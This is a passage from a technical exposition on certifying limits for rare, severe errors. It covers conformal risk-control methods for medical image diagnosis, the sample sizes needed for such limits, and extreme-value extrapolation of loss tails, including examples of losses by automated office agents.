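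Their method, HC-ROCP, starts from a classifier that gives a probability for each diagnosis. An existing method, ROCP, uses these probabilities to choose a set of plausible diagnoses and an action that limits the worst expected loss. HC-ROCP also penalizes an action that would be harmful in a severe case, in proportion to the probability that the case is severe. Varying the penalty gives different candidate policies. Li and Yu test each on separate data and certify it only if the coverage of its diagnosis sets and its rate of severe errors both pass.

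On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, severe errors fell from 4.68% under ROCP to 0.54%, averaged over ten calibration splits. A severe error here meant doing nothing about an abnormal image. The modelled loss, which uses penalties that experts assigned to each combination of action and diagnosis, rose from 0.391 to 1.181. Always taking the safest action would have given a loss of 2.935. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the experts' penalties, which nobody has validated against patients' outcomes. When Li and Yu halved the penalties for harmful actions in severe cases, the error rate rose to about 3%.

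An observed rate of 0.54% is not a guarantee of a rate below 1%. With no errors among n severe cases, the upper limit on the true rate is

1 − η^(1/n),

where η is the chance of a false pass that each test may have. Li and Yu tested many policies and groups at once, so they had to make η very small. Among 42 patients with squamous-cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer in their data, the selected policy made no severe errors. The data could still support only an upper limit of 21.6%. Even a single planned test at 95% confidence would have given 6.9%.

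The same formula gives the smallest number of severe cases that could pass if the policy made no errors at all:

| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 5% limit | Needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 242 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 199 | 1,015 |
| Retinas | 65 | 180 | 918 |

Li and Yu could certify the overall claim for chest X-rays and skin lesions at 5%, but could not certify any claim at 1%. Reducing the candidates to one would lower the number of chest X-rays required from 1,233 to 459, which is still more than they had. Their software withholds any claim the data cannot support, even if the observed error rate is zero, which seems the right default for rare, severe harm.

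For an office agent, the corresponding limit might be that at most 5% of proposed fraudulent payments go through. To show this at 95% confidence, one planned test requires the gate to block all 59 fraudulent payments in a sample. If one proposal in 2,000 is fraudulent, an operator would have to search about 118,000 proposals to find 59. The test counts errors rather than adding up their harm, so it needs no upper limit on severity. Only the severe cases have to be representative, so an operator could look for those specifically instead of labeling every ordinary action. Total harm could still grow if attackers made more attempts, and the limit covers only the kinds of harm listed as severe beforehand.

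*Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, accounts for severity when constructing the prediction set. CNCRC guarantees an upper bound on the risk from catastrophic omissions while trying to keep the sets small enough to be useful. Its conformal scores weight labels by risk, so a system can keep an unlikely but dangerous diagnosis in the set and drop a more likely but harmless one. It performed better than the alternatives on a large clinical benchmark. Users can choose between a more robust version and a more efficient one, so here too extra protection reduces efficiency.

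### Extrapolating beyond the worst recorded case

None of these methods can set a useful limit on events rarer than the calibration data can show. Extreme value theory offers a way around this, at the cost of an assumption about the shape of the tail. It estimates how quickly losses become rarer above a high threshold u and extends that pattern past the largest loss on record. For a wide class of distributions, the tail above u is approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

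P(L > y) ≈ P(L > u) · (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and the shape ξ are estimated from the losses above u. For heavy tails, ξ is the inverse of the tail index a, so a higher ξ means a heavier tail.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) apply this to conformal prediction in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. If an operator with 1,000 calibration cases asks for an interval that fails at most once in 10,000 cases, the standard method returns an infinitely wide one. Their method fits the Pareto tail to the largest 5% of the conformal scores and extrapolates. A point estimate would often be too low, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval. They divide the permitted failure rate between the chance that the confidence interval misses the true level and the chance that a new case exceeds that level.

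In simulations with between 1,000 and 10,000 calibration cases, the point estimate alone failed too often when the sample was small or the target strict. The most cautious version of the confidence interval met nearly every target. In the hardest setting, where 50 scores had to support a limit of 1 in 100,000, numerical problems kept it from returning a usable answer in up to 85% of repetitions. Pasche and colleagues recommend a different type of interval when that happens.

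They also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of data and testing on the next 38. At a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the standard method gave infinite intervals. The new method gave finite intervals that met the target with every forecasting model they tried. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the failure rate, because the target allows only 1.4 failures in 38 years. If days were independent, a method with twice the permitted rate would still have at most one failure about 23% of the time.

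Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of conformal prediction, and that no method can extrapolate with such a guarantee without further assumptions. The Pareto shape is only an approximation at any threshold used in practice. The method also assumes that future extremes will follow the same pattern as past ones. The Aare study leaves out the years after 1999 because of a major shift in the data.

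Small errors in ξ have large effects. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs lose more than $1,000, σ is $1,000, and the operator wants to know what loss only one run in 100,000 will exceed:

| Shape ξ | Loss exceeded once in 100,000 runs | Average loss in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $62,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.7 | $179,000 | $599,000 |
| 0.9 | $557,000 | $5.6 million |
| 1.1 | $1.8 million | Infinite |

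These rows are hard to distinguish with a fit to only 50 losses. If the true ξ is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.24, so all four values are within two standard errors. Across the rows, the loss that one run in 100,000 exceeds varies by a factor of 29, and the average loss beyond it has no upper limit. Extrapolation is therefore safer for estimating how often losses exceed a given level than for estimating expected harm or CVaR.

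Fitting a Pareto tail also works better for rivers than for agents. Large floods have much the same causes as moderate ones, such as heavy rain and melting snow, but an agent's duplicate orders and wrong invitations may have nothing in common with the deletion of a customer database. A Pareto tail can therefore fit a thousand small errors well and still be useless for predicting a severe one, and no test on the small errors would reveal this.
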